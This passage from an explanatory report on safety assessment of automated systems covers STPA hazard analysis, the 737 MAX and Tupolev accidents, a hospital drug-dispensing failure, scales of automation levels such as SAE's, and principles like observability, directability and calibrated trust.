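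HSToday reports that the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. KNKT is harsher, concluding that Boeing failed to submit required documents. The NTSB worried that manufacturers might have made assumptions like Boeing's about other aircraft, and recommended that their safety assessments consider every alert that could accompany a failure. In its later review of the redesigned 737 MAX, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands, the power of MCAS and the crew's recognition and response as separate safety issues.

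### How STPA finds hazards when nothing has failed

The 737 MAX accidents began with a faulty sensor. An accident can also happen when every part works as specified, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and Thomas give another example, a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012.

Jets slow down on the runway partly with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Opening them in the air is dangerous, so the Tupolev would open them only when switches detected weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly and slightly late in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual, so they quickly raised the engine power to brake harder. With the reversers closed, this pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

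STPA, a hazard analysis method that models people and machines as control loops, has four steps. A simplified analysis of this landing could go as follows.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The losses are death, injury and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft does not slow enough to stop on the runway. Another is that the reversers open in the air.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls each thing, and what feedback comes back. The pilots set the engine power and ask for the reversers to open. The software decides whether to open them. It gets feedback from the switches on the wheels, while the pilots get theirs from the cockpit displays and from feeling the aircraft slow down.
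3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, including what the person or software might wrongly believe at that moment.

The third step produces a table like this one.

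| Command | Hazardous to leave out when ... | Hazardous to give when ... | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software opens the reversers | The aircraft has landed and needs them to stop | The aircraft is in the air | They open too late on a short runway | They close before the aircraft has slowed enough |
| Pilots raise engine power to brake | The reversers are open and the brakes alone are too weak | The reversers are closed | Power rises before the reversers have opened | Power stays high after the reversers have closed |

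The Moscow accident appears in the second row, where the pilots raise the power while the reversers are closed. In the fourth step, the analysts would ask why pilots might do this. One answer is that the reversers have always opened before, and the pilots do not notice in time that they have stayed closed. The designers could then require a clear signal whenever the software stops the reversers from opening, or prevent high power in that situation. The first row contains a conflict, since making the reversers easier to open would help on a wet or windy runway but increase the risk that they open in the air.

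An assessor who counted component failures would miss the hazard. The way the aircraft landed kept the switches from activating, the software kept the reversers closed as its designers intended, and the engines delivered the power the pilots commanded. If the boundary contained only the software and the reversers, keeping the reversers closed would look like a success. The hazard appears once the boundary also includes the pilots and what they believe about the reversers.

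### What STPA leaves open

STPA gives no probabilities. The table shows that pilots might raise the power while the reversers are closed, but not whether this is likely to happen every year or once in a thousand years. A company with 50 scenarios and enough money to fix 10 would need some other way to choose between them. STPA alone also cannot show that an aircraft meets a numerical target, such as one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

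Leveson and Thomas regard the usual probabilities as misleading. Calculating them requires treating failures as random events with a stable pattern, and they argue that software and people do not behave this way. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

This argument is strong for design mistakes, because a software flaw is present from the start rather than appearing at random. It seems weaker for the conditions that expose the flaw. An airline can count how often soft landings coincide with crosswinds, and researchers can measure how often pilots recover in a simulator, as long as they simulate the right situation. So it makes sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate how likely they are where data exist.

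Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. But they are advocates of the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. Comparisons by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

STPA also depends on the control structure the analysts draw. If they leave out a connection because they believe two parts are separate, they will probably not discover it in the later steps.

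### The frozen dispensing unit

Wears and Cook's *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure* describes a hospital where two apparently separate systems turned out to be connected. The hospital kept most of its drugs in 40 computer-controlled dispensing units. A software interlock let nurses take a drug only if the hospital's information system contained a pharmacist-approved order. The emergency department did not use this interlock because its patients could not wait for approval.

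When the information system crashed, operators in the pharmacy began to disable the interlock so that nurses on the wards could still get drugs. This required the pharmacy's computer to exchange messages with each unit about every item the unit held. The operators assumed the emergency department would be unaffected, but its units were on the same network, and a flood of messages froze them too. Nobody found out exactly why the flood occurred, or why a unit in the emergency department stayed frozen after most of the others had recovered.

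At about this time, a patient in the department developed severe breathing problems. A nurse went to the unit for drugs and found that the keyboard did not respond and the screen showed "Printer not available". Staff searched elsewhere and found some of the drugs on top of another unit, waiting to be restocked. The unit had an emergency bypass, but a pharmacist decided against using it because the drawers and bins were not labeled with drug names. Instead, runners brought drugs from the main pharmacy one floor below. The patient had received all the drugs needed about 30 minutes after the emergency began, and later went home. The unit worked again after 45 minutes.

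People in the hospital disagreed about what the incident meant. Some believed it showed that the system was safe, since the staff had solved the problem and nobody was harmed. The nurses no longer trusted the units and began to hoard drugs, which undermined the stock control the units were supposed to provide.

The chapter *Setting a Safety Boundary* attributes the dispute to where each side drew the system's boundary. The medical staff left themselves out of the system and judged that the machine had failed in an emergency, while the managers counted the staff as part of the system and judged that it had delivered the drugs.

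The managers' boundary is better for judging whether patients get their drugs, but it does not support the managers' conclusion. Even if staff recovered from only 60% of such failures, most incidents would end well, so one good outcome is weak evidence of the recovery rate. This recovery also depended partly on luck, because some of the drugs happened to be on top of another unit. Managers who count the staff as part of the system have to ask what the staff need to recover from a failure, such as spare drugs, labelled drawers and enough people to act as runners.

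The hospital's planners knew that a unit might break down, and they expected the "crash cart", a trolley of drugs for cardiac arrest, to cover the most urgent cases, but nobody had tested this assumption. They did not think of patients who urgently needed other drugs to avoid a cardiac arrest. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety objections, but Wears and Cook report that they were not on the formal planning team and that others dismissed them as obstructive. Discussing a few imaginary patients might have been enough to find the gap.

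The *Setting a Safety Boundary* chapter also notes that neither side said whether the patient was part of the system, and suggests that an assessment of the dispensing units could reasonably leave the patient out. This seems right only if the assessors state how long patients can wait, because thirty minutes was soon enough for this patient but another might have died.

### Should the definition of safety change?

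Industry standards can also narrow an assessment through their definitions. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a possible source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the "item" under assessment, and a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. A driverless taxi that stops in its lane because its software's confidence is too low to continue may be doing exactly what its designers intended. A literal reading of the definition would not count this as a hazard, even if an ambulance is stuck behind the taxi.

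Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that such definitions no longer suit vehicles without drivers. They discuss two other standards that go further. ISO 21448 covers hazards from incomplete specifications and technical limits, but still emphasises crashes. UL 4600 counts other losses, such as property damage, but its safety cases cover only a given environment. Without a driver, the vehicle itself usually has to recognise that it has left that environment and respond safely.

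One proposal is to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint would usually be that the risk is low enough, but others could come from the law or from the people the vehicle affects. The definition of a loss would include harm to society, such as delays to emergency services. The safety case would no longer be limited to a given environment.

An example adapted from the paper, with made-up numbers, shows why it calls for constraints as well as a limit on total risk. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and new vehicles reduce the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. An assessor who looks only at the total would approve the vehicles, while one who applies a constraint on harm to pedestrians would reject them. Both decisions are defensible, but an assessment that reported only the total would hide the disagreement.

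Koopman and Widen argue against keeping the old definitions and interpreting them more generously, because companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation makes compliance cheapest. This is a good reason to change the standards, but perhaps not all of safety engineering, because analysts using STPA, for example, can already count a delayed ambulance as a loss.

Koopman and Widen also leave others to make the difficult decision of whose constraints count and what to do when these conflict. The people assessing a vehicle would need to know both. Koopman and Widen describe their definitions as the start of a discussion.

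### Can a wide boundary make the analysis unmanageable?

If the assessment of a taxi service should include the ambulance, perhaps it should also include the hospital and the rest of the city's traffic. *Setting a Safety Boundary* warns that a larger system takes more time, people and money to analyse, and that a fixed budget then has to cover more work. The work can also grow faster than the system. Ten parts form 45 pairs that could affect each other, while 40 parts form 780. An analyst who tries to examine every pair may not examine any of them properly.

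Koopman and Widen accept much of this objection. They think a vehicle developer's safety team usually cannot analyze every hazard in the wider system. They would instead turn the concerns of outsiders into rules for the vehicle. For example, a rule might require the vehicle to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the vehicle's software expects no collision, or to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules are easy to check, but somebody has to think of them first, and both examples address problems that had already occurred on real streets.

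Another answer is to nest the analyses. Analysts study each group of parts in detail and do a broader, less detailed analysis of how the groups work together. In the broader analysis, they also check the assumptions they made about each group's surroundings. If the 40 parts fall into four groups of 10, there are 180 pairs of parts within the groups and 6 pairs of groups, so the analysts examine 186 combinations instead of all 780 pairs of parts.

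This reduction works only if the groups affect each other solely in the ways the analysts have listed. In the hospital, the operators treated the interlock on the wards and the units in the emergency department as separate, but the shared network connected them. It therefore makes sense to look first for anything several groups share, such as a network, a power supply, a sensor or the attention of the same person.

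Nesting can also fail when information does not pass between the levels. Aircraft manufacturers already nest their analyses. According to KNKT, they start with the functions of the whole aircraft, work down to individual systems, and then check from the components upwards. Yet for the 737 MAX, the assumption about pilots was accepted without a realistic test, and the new limit of 2.5 degrees did not reach every document that depended on it.

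A useful record of an interface assumption would include the evidence for it and the changes that would make that evidence outdated. For MCAS, it might have read: "Crews correct an unwanted nose-down movement before it becomes dangerous. This was tested with a faulty sensor and all the resulting alerts, for repeated movements of up to 0.6 degrees. The tests must be repeated if the limit changes." Increasing the limit to 2.5 degrees would then have required new tests.

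Analysts cannot test every assumption this thoroughly, but they can find the ones that matter most by replacing each with a pessimistic value and repeating the calculation. If a recovery rate of 60% instead of 99% would change a hazard's rating or the number of sensors it requires, they should test that rate before spending the budget on a wider boundary.

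## How to describe the form of automation

An assessor needs a written description of what the automation does and what it leaves to people before estimating how often people will recover from a failure. A label such as "automated" or "level 2" doesn't give enough detail. It works better to list the functions inside the system boundary and describe each one separately.

*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes automation along six dimensions: level, function, process, mode, flexibility and reliability. O'Hara and colleagues developed the scheme for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who review new nuclear plants, but they also studied systems outside the industry and think their guidance applies to many of them.

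### The six dimensions

The function is the kind of work the machine does. An alarm system does monitoring and detection, and a program that works out why a reading is abnormal does situation assessment. A computerised procedure that reads plant data and recommends a course of action does response planning. Software that sends a series of control commands does response implementation, and software that brings up the right display for the situation does interface management.

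The level is how much of this work the machine does by itself. O'Hara and colleagues use five levels, adapted from a scheme by Charles Billings, who wrote about automation in aircraft.

1. Manual operation: people do everything.
2. Shared operation: the machine does some parts of a task and people do the others.
3. Operation by consent: the machine acts when people direct it to. They watch closely, approve its actions and can step in.
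4. Operation by exception: the machine does everything unless specified circumstances arise. People must then approve critical decisions, and they may step in.
5. Autonomous operation: the machine does everything. People watch it and act as a backup if this is necessary, feasible and permitted.

The choice between consent and exception affects how many remote helpers San Francisco's driverless taxis need. A car that waited for a helper at every dark traffic signal would operate by consent. Waymo's cars request confirmation only sometimes, so they operate by exception. This requires far fewer helpers until something like a power cut makes the exceptions common.

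The process is how the machine gets from its inputs to its output, for example with a control algorithm or a set of logical rules. Two machines can perform the same function at the same level and still behave differently because their rules differ.

A mode is one of several ways a machine can perform the same function, and only one mode is active at a time. A navigation device may have a driving mode and a pedestrian mode. In a city with one-way streets, these can produce completely different routes to the same address, so a person who forgets which mode is on may follow the wrong route.

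Flexibility concerns who or what can change the division of work. In some systems it is fixed, in adaptable automation a person can change it, and in adaptive automation the machine can. For instance, a computerised procedure may normally use operation by consent, running through a set of steps and then stopping for the operator. If the operator switches to shared operation to control each step, the automation is adaptable. If the automation makes the switch itself, perhaps because it has measured a change in the operator's workload, it is adaptive. O'Hara and colleagues blur this distinction by also listing an operator's own decision among the triggers for adaptive automation. It seems clearer to record who or what starts each change.

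A single reliability figure can mislead, even for a task as simple as sounding an alarm. For example, an alarm system might make 1,000 checks, 10 of which involve a real fault. If it sounds for 9 of the faults and also gives 50 false alarms, it is right 949 times, or about 95% of the time. An alarm that never sounded would be right 99% of the time. Recording misses and false alarms separately is more useful. This system misses 1 fault in 10, and only 9 of its 59 alarms are real, so operators may well begin to ignore it.

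### The Ford's speed control as an example

The following table applies the six dimensions to the adaptive cruise control of the Ford in the San Antonio crash.

| Dimension | Entry for the speed control |
|---|---|
| Function | Detecting vehicles ahead, and braking or accelerating |
| Level | Shared operation: the car adjusts its speed, and the driver watches the road and brakes when the car does not |
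| Process | Above 65 mph, the car does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving |
| Mode | Hands-on, or hands-free at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways |
| Flexibility | The driver can take over at any time, and the car switches from hands-free to hands-on mode above 80 mph |
| Reliability | Different for moving and stationary vehicles, so it needs separate figures |

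The process entry matters most for understanding the crash, because another car with the same function, level and modes could still brake for the stationary Honda. The Ford's automatic emergency braking needs its own table because it works by a different rule.

It would help to add entries for the operating conditions and, in plain words, the person's remaining job. For the Ford, the second entry might read "watch the road continuously and brake for anything the car ignores". This raises the question of how drivers were supposed to know that "anything" included stationary vehicles at highway speed.

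### Ten levels and four functions

Readers will also meet older and more general scales. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best known, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines.

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
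6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for this.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

This scale measures several things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer's advice becomes more specific. The person's silence counts as refusal at level 5 but as approval at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work but tells the person less about it, so a designer could lower a system from level 9 to level 7 by adding a message to a screen.

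*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions match the nuclear scheme fairly closely, except that they include nothing like interface management.

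In the earlier example of a taxi at a dark signal, the sensors collect information automatically and the software analyses the scene. If the analysis is uncertain, the software requests confirmation from a helper that the car may go, and the car then drives across by itself. Acquiring information and carrying out the action are fully automatic, and the analysis mostly is. The choice of action, however, is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the car waits for approval. An average over the four functions would be high and would hide the step where the backlog formed.

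### The SAE driving levels

The most familiar numbered scale of automation comes from the car industry. Its current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent, but ISO has marked it for revision, so some details may change.

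The scale covers steering, speed control, and monitoring and responding to the surroundings. It leaves out planning, such as deciding where to go and when. It also separates ordinary driving from the fallback, the response required when the automation fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions.

| SAE level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
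|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, machine the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Machine | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Machine | Machine | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Limited |
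| 5 | Full driving automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Unlimited |

An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not the car. One car could offer cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic jam feature at level 3 and automatic parking at level 4. BlueCruise is at level 2. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Describing the Ford only by an SAE level would therefore leave out automatic emergency braking, one of the two functions that might have stopped the car.

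Manufacturers assign the SAE level according to what they intend the feature to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would determine the level. If the person in the driver's seat falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving, they still count as ready to take over. A prototype intended for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. An SAE level therefore describes who is supposed to do what, and an assessor cannot use it as evidence that the person will do it.

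SAE International wants descriptions to state both the SAE level and the operating conditions, because the level alone does not show how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, yet a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

The 2021 edition also added terms for remote support and sharpened the distinction between levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A taxi that asks a remote helper for advice can be level 4, because the car still does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop. If it needed a remote person to take over the driving whenever the automation reached its limits, it would be level 3. A level 4 service may therefore still need many helpers, so the description has to state their number and workload separately.

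### What SAE level 3 requires of the driver

Frizell and Weir, citing the 2016 edition, summarise SAE level 3 as "Automation in control but driver monitoring required". The 2021 edition is explicit that the person does not need to supervise the car, but must be ready to take over when the car requests it. The person must also react to an obvious failure that the car may not report, such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it.

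The difference matters because Frizell and Weir make two objections to level 3: people are bad at watching for long periods, and they cannot step in well at short notice when they have not been following the situation. Under the SAE definitions, the first objection applies mainly to level 2, where the driver has to supervise the whole time. For cars, Frizell and Weir advise going straight from level 2 to level 4, which would avoid sudden takeovers but could leave drivers with the long periods of watching that Frizell and Weir warn about.

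Frizell and Weir's objection about stepping in does apply to level 3, where the disagreement is partly about how much warning the machine can give. The SAE definition assumes that the takeover request comes early enough for an appropriate response, while Frizell and Weir expect automation to fail rapidly and in the most complex situations. Both can be right about different events, since a car can detect the end of a motorway in advance but perhaps not a mattress falling from a lorry. An assessor should therefore list the reasons for a takeover separately and record how much warning each one allows.

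Similar confusion is likely whenever someone mentions a level without naming the scale. The table compares what the scales measure and includes the SAE scale as Frizell and Weir adapted it for warships.

| Scale | What it measures | What a level applies to | Meaning of "level 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | How far the computer advises, acts without approval and keeps the person informed | A decision and the resulting action | The computer narrows the options to a few |
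| Parasuraman and colleagues, manual to automatic | How automatic each kind of work is | Each of four functions | None, since the scale is continuous |
| O'Hara and colleagues, 1 to 5 | How much of an activity the machine does, and when people must approve | An activity | The machine acts when people direct it to |
| SAE, 0 to 5 | Who drives, who handles the fallback, and whether the operating conditions are limited | A driving feature in use | The machine drives, and a person takes over on request |
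| Frizell and Weir, 0 to 5 | Whether the operator or the automation is in control | One operator's work with one automated task | The machine is in control, and a person monitors it |

### One label for a whole ship

Frizell and Weir adapted the scale because a warship has many jobs besides steering. A single label can hide situations like the one in their example, where one person on a team ends up watching two automated subtasks.

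Suppose the four subtasks are steering, engines, electrical power and cooling. At first every operator has substantial help from automation but remains in control, so all four subtasks are at level 2 on the ship scale. The designers then automate power and cooling and leave one person to monitor both, which puts these two at level 3.

No single label describes the result well. A label based on the least automated subtask puts the ship at level 2 both before and after the change, which leaves out the new monitoring job. A label based on the most automated subtask puts the ship at level 3, which wrongly suggests that the people at the helm and the engines have become monitors too. An average gives 2.5, which matches nobody's job. A working group of the European Defence Agency produced a scale for whole vessels, and Frizell and Weir think it may suit small ones. For a ship with a crew, they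 would classify each system separately.

Even a separate level for each subtask does not show that the same person watches both power and cooling. Suppose each system needs that person's help for one hour in every 100. If the problems are independent, they coincide in only one hour out of 10,000, but battle damage could easily disrupt both systems at once. The assessor should therefore also list everything each person has to watch, approve or take over.

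Frizell and Weir would prefer to avoid this job. They recommend either keeping the operator in control, at level 2 or below, or automating a complete subtask so thoroughly that nobody has to step in. They accept that the automation will still fail sometimes. This seems reasonable for something the ship can do without for a while, but harder to accept for cooling if the engines or weapons would soon overheat. They allow full automation of such subtasks too, provided that failure is extremely unlikely and the benefit is large.

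### The case against levels

Some researchers object to the idea of levels itself, not just to careless labels. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues note that many methods of sharing work between people and machines, including adaptive automation, use levels of autonomy to decide who does what. They want designers to focus instead on interdependence, or how people and machines depend on each other while they work. A level describes how much the machine does alone. For the person watching power and cooling, it leaves out which readings to follow, what the machines need from that person, and who can help if both fail.

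This matters most when the machine turns out less capable than its designers hoped. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule that robots in use fall short of their intended level of autonomy, which creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had this problem when they waited on hold for Waymo.

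Shneiderman also objects that a scale from human control to full automation implies that every step towards automation takes some control away from the person. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low in both. A surgical robot can be high in both, since it helps the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

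The surgical robot shows that human control and automation need not add up to a fixed sum, but in some cases more of one does mean less of the other. At SAE levels 1 to 3, the car hands over the driving as soon as the person asks, but at levels 4 and 5 it may delay. For instance, a car in a fast convoy with very small gaps might first leave the convoy, because a human driver may be unable to keep such gaps safely. The delay sensibly limits the person's control. Shneiderman also approves of devices that limit human control, such as an interlock on reverse thrust like the one in the Tupolev accident. Two axes describe automation better than one, but plotting the Tupolev's system on them would not have revealed the problem in that accident, which lay partly in what the pilots believed.

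Even Sheridan, one of the people behind the levels, has had doubts about them. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that he was surprised people had taken the published levels so seriously. Shneiderman also cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board that called levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

### Replies and newer proposals

The complaint that levels ignore people is too strong for the SAE scale. The scale's first stated purpose is to clarify the role of the human driver, and it sets out what the person must do at every level. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the scale's tenth anniversary, describes how it began as common technical terminology and later expanded to recognise human roles. SAE International also insists that a higher number is not better, and it avoids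 the word "control" because it has too many meanings. But the scale covers only the role that designers expect a person to play, so it cannot replace a description of the person's actual work.

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They made its effects on human performance the main test of whether a given level of automation is appropriate. In their model, choosing a level starts an investigation into the person's work.

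The numbers are harder to defend as a way of communicating with the public. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people keep reading the SAE levels as a ranking, and that some suppliers advertise "L2+" systems although the scale doesn't allow this. It also cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first car with a level 3 system had reached the European market. The levels may not be the main cause of this, since carmakers also give level 2 systems names containing the word "pilot".

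Specialists can also misclassify systems. Kim and colleagues place lane-keeping assistance at SAE level 1, although SAE excludes it from the scale because it intervenes only momentarily. They probably mean continuous lane centring, which belongs at that level.

Their own study is small, based on one workshop of seven experts in Europe and a selection of documents. Its most useful finding for an assessor is that professionals already stop using the levels when they need precision. Manufacturers use them to set rough goals for a new car and then discuss specific features. Policymakers do much the same when they write detailed rules. The owner's manuals they examined, including the one for BlueCruise, do not use the levels at all.

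Kim and colleagues recommend describing what the machine can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. Experts would get detailed categories, and the public would get a few driving modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. It is unclear which mode would include SAE level 3. "Supervised" would be wrong because the person may stop watching, but "unsupervised" could make people forget that they must be ready to take over. The European project MEDIATOR has a similar problem because it puts SAE levels 3 and 4 in one category, even though people must respond to a request to take over at level 3 but not at level 4.

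Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has a better scheme, with three modes called assisted, automated and autonomous. In the automated mode, the car is responsible for driving but the driver must take over on request, so the driver's duty remains clear. Kim and colleagues concede that it is difficult to propose a scheme clearly better than SAE's.

An assessor can use a level of automation as a heading, such as "SAE level 2, hands-free, on mapped highways at up to 80 mph", and put the function-by-function description underneath. The full description can become long, because 20 functions with six dimensions each need 120 entries. It makes sense to begin with the functions that a person has to watch, approve or take over, since a mistake in those entries would also put the wrong recovery rate into the safety assessment.

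## The principles of human-automation interaction and how to check each

Once an assessor has described what the automation does and what it leaves to people, they can judge whether people have the information and controls to do their part. Researchers and agencies have published many overlapping sets of principles for this. Eight working principles cover most of their content: clear authority, observability, predictability, directability, calibrated trust, well-directed attention, manageable workload and safe handling of failures.

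### The published sets

Many of the rules come from Charles Billings, whose levels of automation O'Hara and colleagues adapted for nuclear plants. Billings held that the user must stay in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. The FAA based much of its 2003 guidance for designers on this work. O'Hara and colleagues later derived nine general principles from research on automation in several industries.

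Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, concentrate on just three principles for robots that work with people. At the American research organisation MITRE, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, sorted a long list of design requirements into ten themes. CIEHF's *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022) gives nine principles for decision-makers with little background in the subject. (CIEHF is the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body.)

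| Working principle | FAA, largely after Billings | O'Hara and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues | McDermott and colleagues | CIEHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear authority | User in command | Locus of authority | Not separate | Part of directability | Balance of authority, responsibility and control |
| Observability | Users know the mode, intent, function and output | Situation awareness | Observability | Observability, common ground | Unambiguous communication |
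| Predictability | Predictable behaviour | Understanding the automation | Predictability | Predictability | No automation surprises |
| Directability | Manual override | Interaction and control | Directability | Directability | Not separate |
| Calibrated trust | Training in when to rely on it | Well-calibrated trust | Not separate | Calibrated trust | Not separate |
| Well-directed attention | No interruptions at bad moments | Messages graded by importance | Part of observability | Directing attention | Not separate |
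| Manageable workload | Neither too much nor too little | Little work from secondary tasks | Not separate | Part of information presentation | Realistic demands on people |
| Safe handling of failures | Obvious failures, manual backup | Managing failures | Not separate | Part of adaptability | Realistic hopes of intervention |

Some published principles are not among the eight because they belong to earlier steps. For example, CIEHF's first three are about seeing the automation as part of a larger system, expecting people's roles to change, and stating which functions the machine performs. Others, such as McDermott and colleagues' theme of helping people compare alternative solutions, are left out because they apply mainly to planning tools.

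The agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from each other. O'Hara and colleagues drew on the FAA's guidance. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) took many rules from the US nuclear regulator when they drafted a replacement for the FAA's automation chapter in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*. O'Hara and colleagues also warn that many of the studies they reviewed tested students on fairly simple tasks at desktop computers, whereas nuclear plant operators are highly trained and use complex displays.

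Newer sets of principles have not settled this. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) condenses a review of 120 articles into 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and 13 others each used a revised version to evaluate two technologies. These trials improved the wording but did not test whether the heuristics lead to safer designs, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for that research.

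Other sets cover a single kind of product. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2019) propose principles for the displays and controls of automated cars. Austroads' *Guideline for Incorporating Human Factors in Human Machine Interface* (2026) contains 54 principles for in-vehicle systems, including where to place a device and which functions to restrict. This detail helps dashboard designers, but most of it would be of little use to someone assessing a reactor.

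### Authority and directability

Clear authority means that everyone involved knows who may take each action, who may overrule it, and when. Without this, two parties might each wait for the other to act, or a person might be responsible for something they cannot control.

Johnson and colleagues describe a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. It sent its operator a picture whenever it could not determine whether it could drive past an obstacle. If the operator did not answer in time, the robot made the decision itself. This division of authority is clear as long as the operator knows the deadline. Otherwise it would break the principle, because the robot might drive on while the operator was still studying the picture.

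Directability means that a person can change what the automation is doing as well as switch it off. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a planning tool in which the operator locks the parts of a plan that must not change. The operator can then correct one part of the machine's work without taking over all of it.

Jalaeian and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as automation that did not defer to people. The pilots could turn off the stabiliser's motor, but they first had to work out which problem they had. An assessor who asked only whether an override existed would have passed the aircraft, so it is better to ask whether people can use the override in time, before they have diagnosed the fault.

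### Observability and predictability

Observability means that a person can see what the automation is doing and how the work is going. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate it with automation that keeps the water in a tank at a constant level. The tank normally needs 20 litres a minute, and the pump can supply 50. If a leak of 25 litres a minute opens, the automation raises the flow to 45 and the level does not change. Operators who see only the level will not notice the leak until it exceeds 30 litres a minute, when the pump can no longer keep up. They then have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. A display that also shows the flow would reveal the leak as soon as it opened.

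This kind of problem is easy to miss because a display that shows only the level is still accurate. The automation masks the fault by compensating for it, so people need to see how much it is compensating as well as the results.

Predictability means that a person can foresee what the automation will do next. According to the FAA, it helps people recognise a malfunction because they know what normal behaviour looks like. McDermott and colleagues give an example of good design from Auto-GCAS, a system that pulls an aircraft up to stop it hitting the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows, and the system acts when their tips touch. The pilot can see how much time is left without reading a number.

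The Ford's undisclosed 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles, by contrast, breaks the principle. A driver who had seen the car brake for a queue in town could reasonably have expected it to do the same on the highway.

It is less clear how predictable automation has to be. McDermott and colleagues require its behaviour to match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", which probably no complex machine can achieve. Johnson and colleagues require its actions to be predictable enough for others to rely on when planning their own. The second requirement seems more useful, because an assessor can list and check the decisions that depend on a prediction.

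### Trust and attention

Calibrated trust means people rely on the automation as much as it deserves in a given situation. McDermott and colleagues imagine a system that reports that it is 99% accurate at identifying targets over land but misses 22% of targets over water. The system meets the principle because its user knows to check more carefully over water.

Reporting only an overall detection rate would violate this principle. Suppose the system finds 99% of 900 targets on land and 78% of 100 targets on water. Its overall rate is about 97% (969 of 1,000). Someone who saw only that rate would expect the system to miss about 3 in 100 targets on water, but it misses 22.

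The FAA notes that people who trust automation a lot may overlook its errors, so the aim is not simply to raise trust. It also notes that trust usually falls suddenly after a failure but recovers slowly, so one failure over water could lead a user to neglect a system that still works very well over land.

Automation directs attention well when it interrupts people for things that matter, at a time when they can act on them. In another of McDermott and colleagues' examples, an assistant immediately alerts an operator who has missed a critical step in a life-critical process, but waits two minutes, until the process is over, to report new sensor information.

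Jalaeian and colleagues give an example of the opposite. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below the alarm threshold of many hospital monitors, so the alarm sounds constantly although nothing is wrong. The threshold may be sensible for most patients, but staff who hear the alarm all day may respond slowly when the runner is in trouble. Displaying the runner's usual heart rate would at least show staff that the threshold does not suit this patient.

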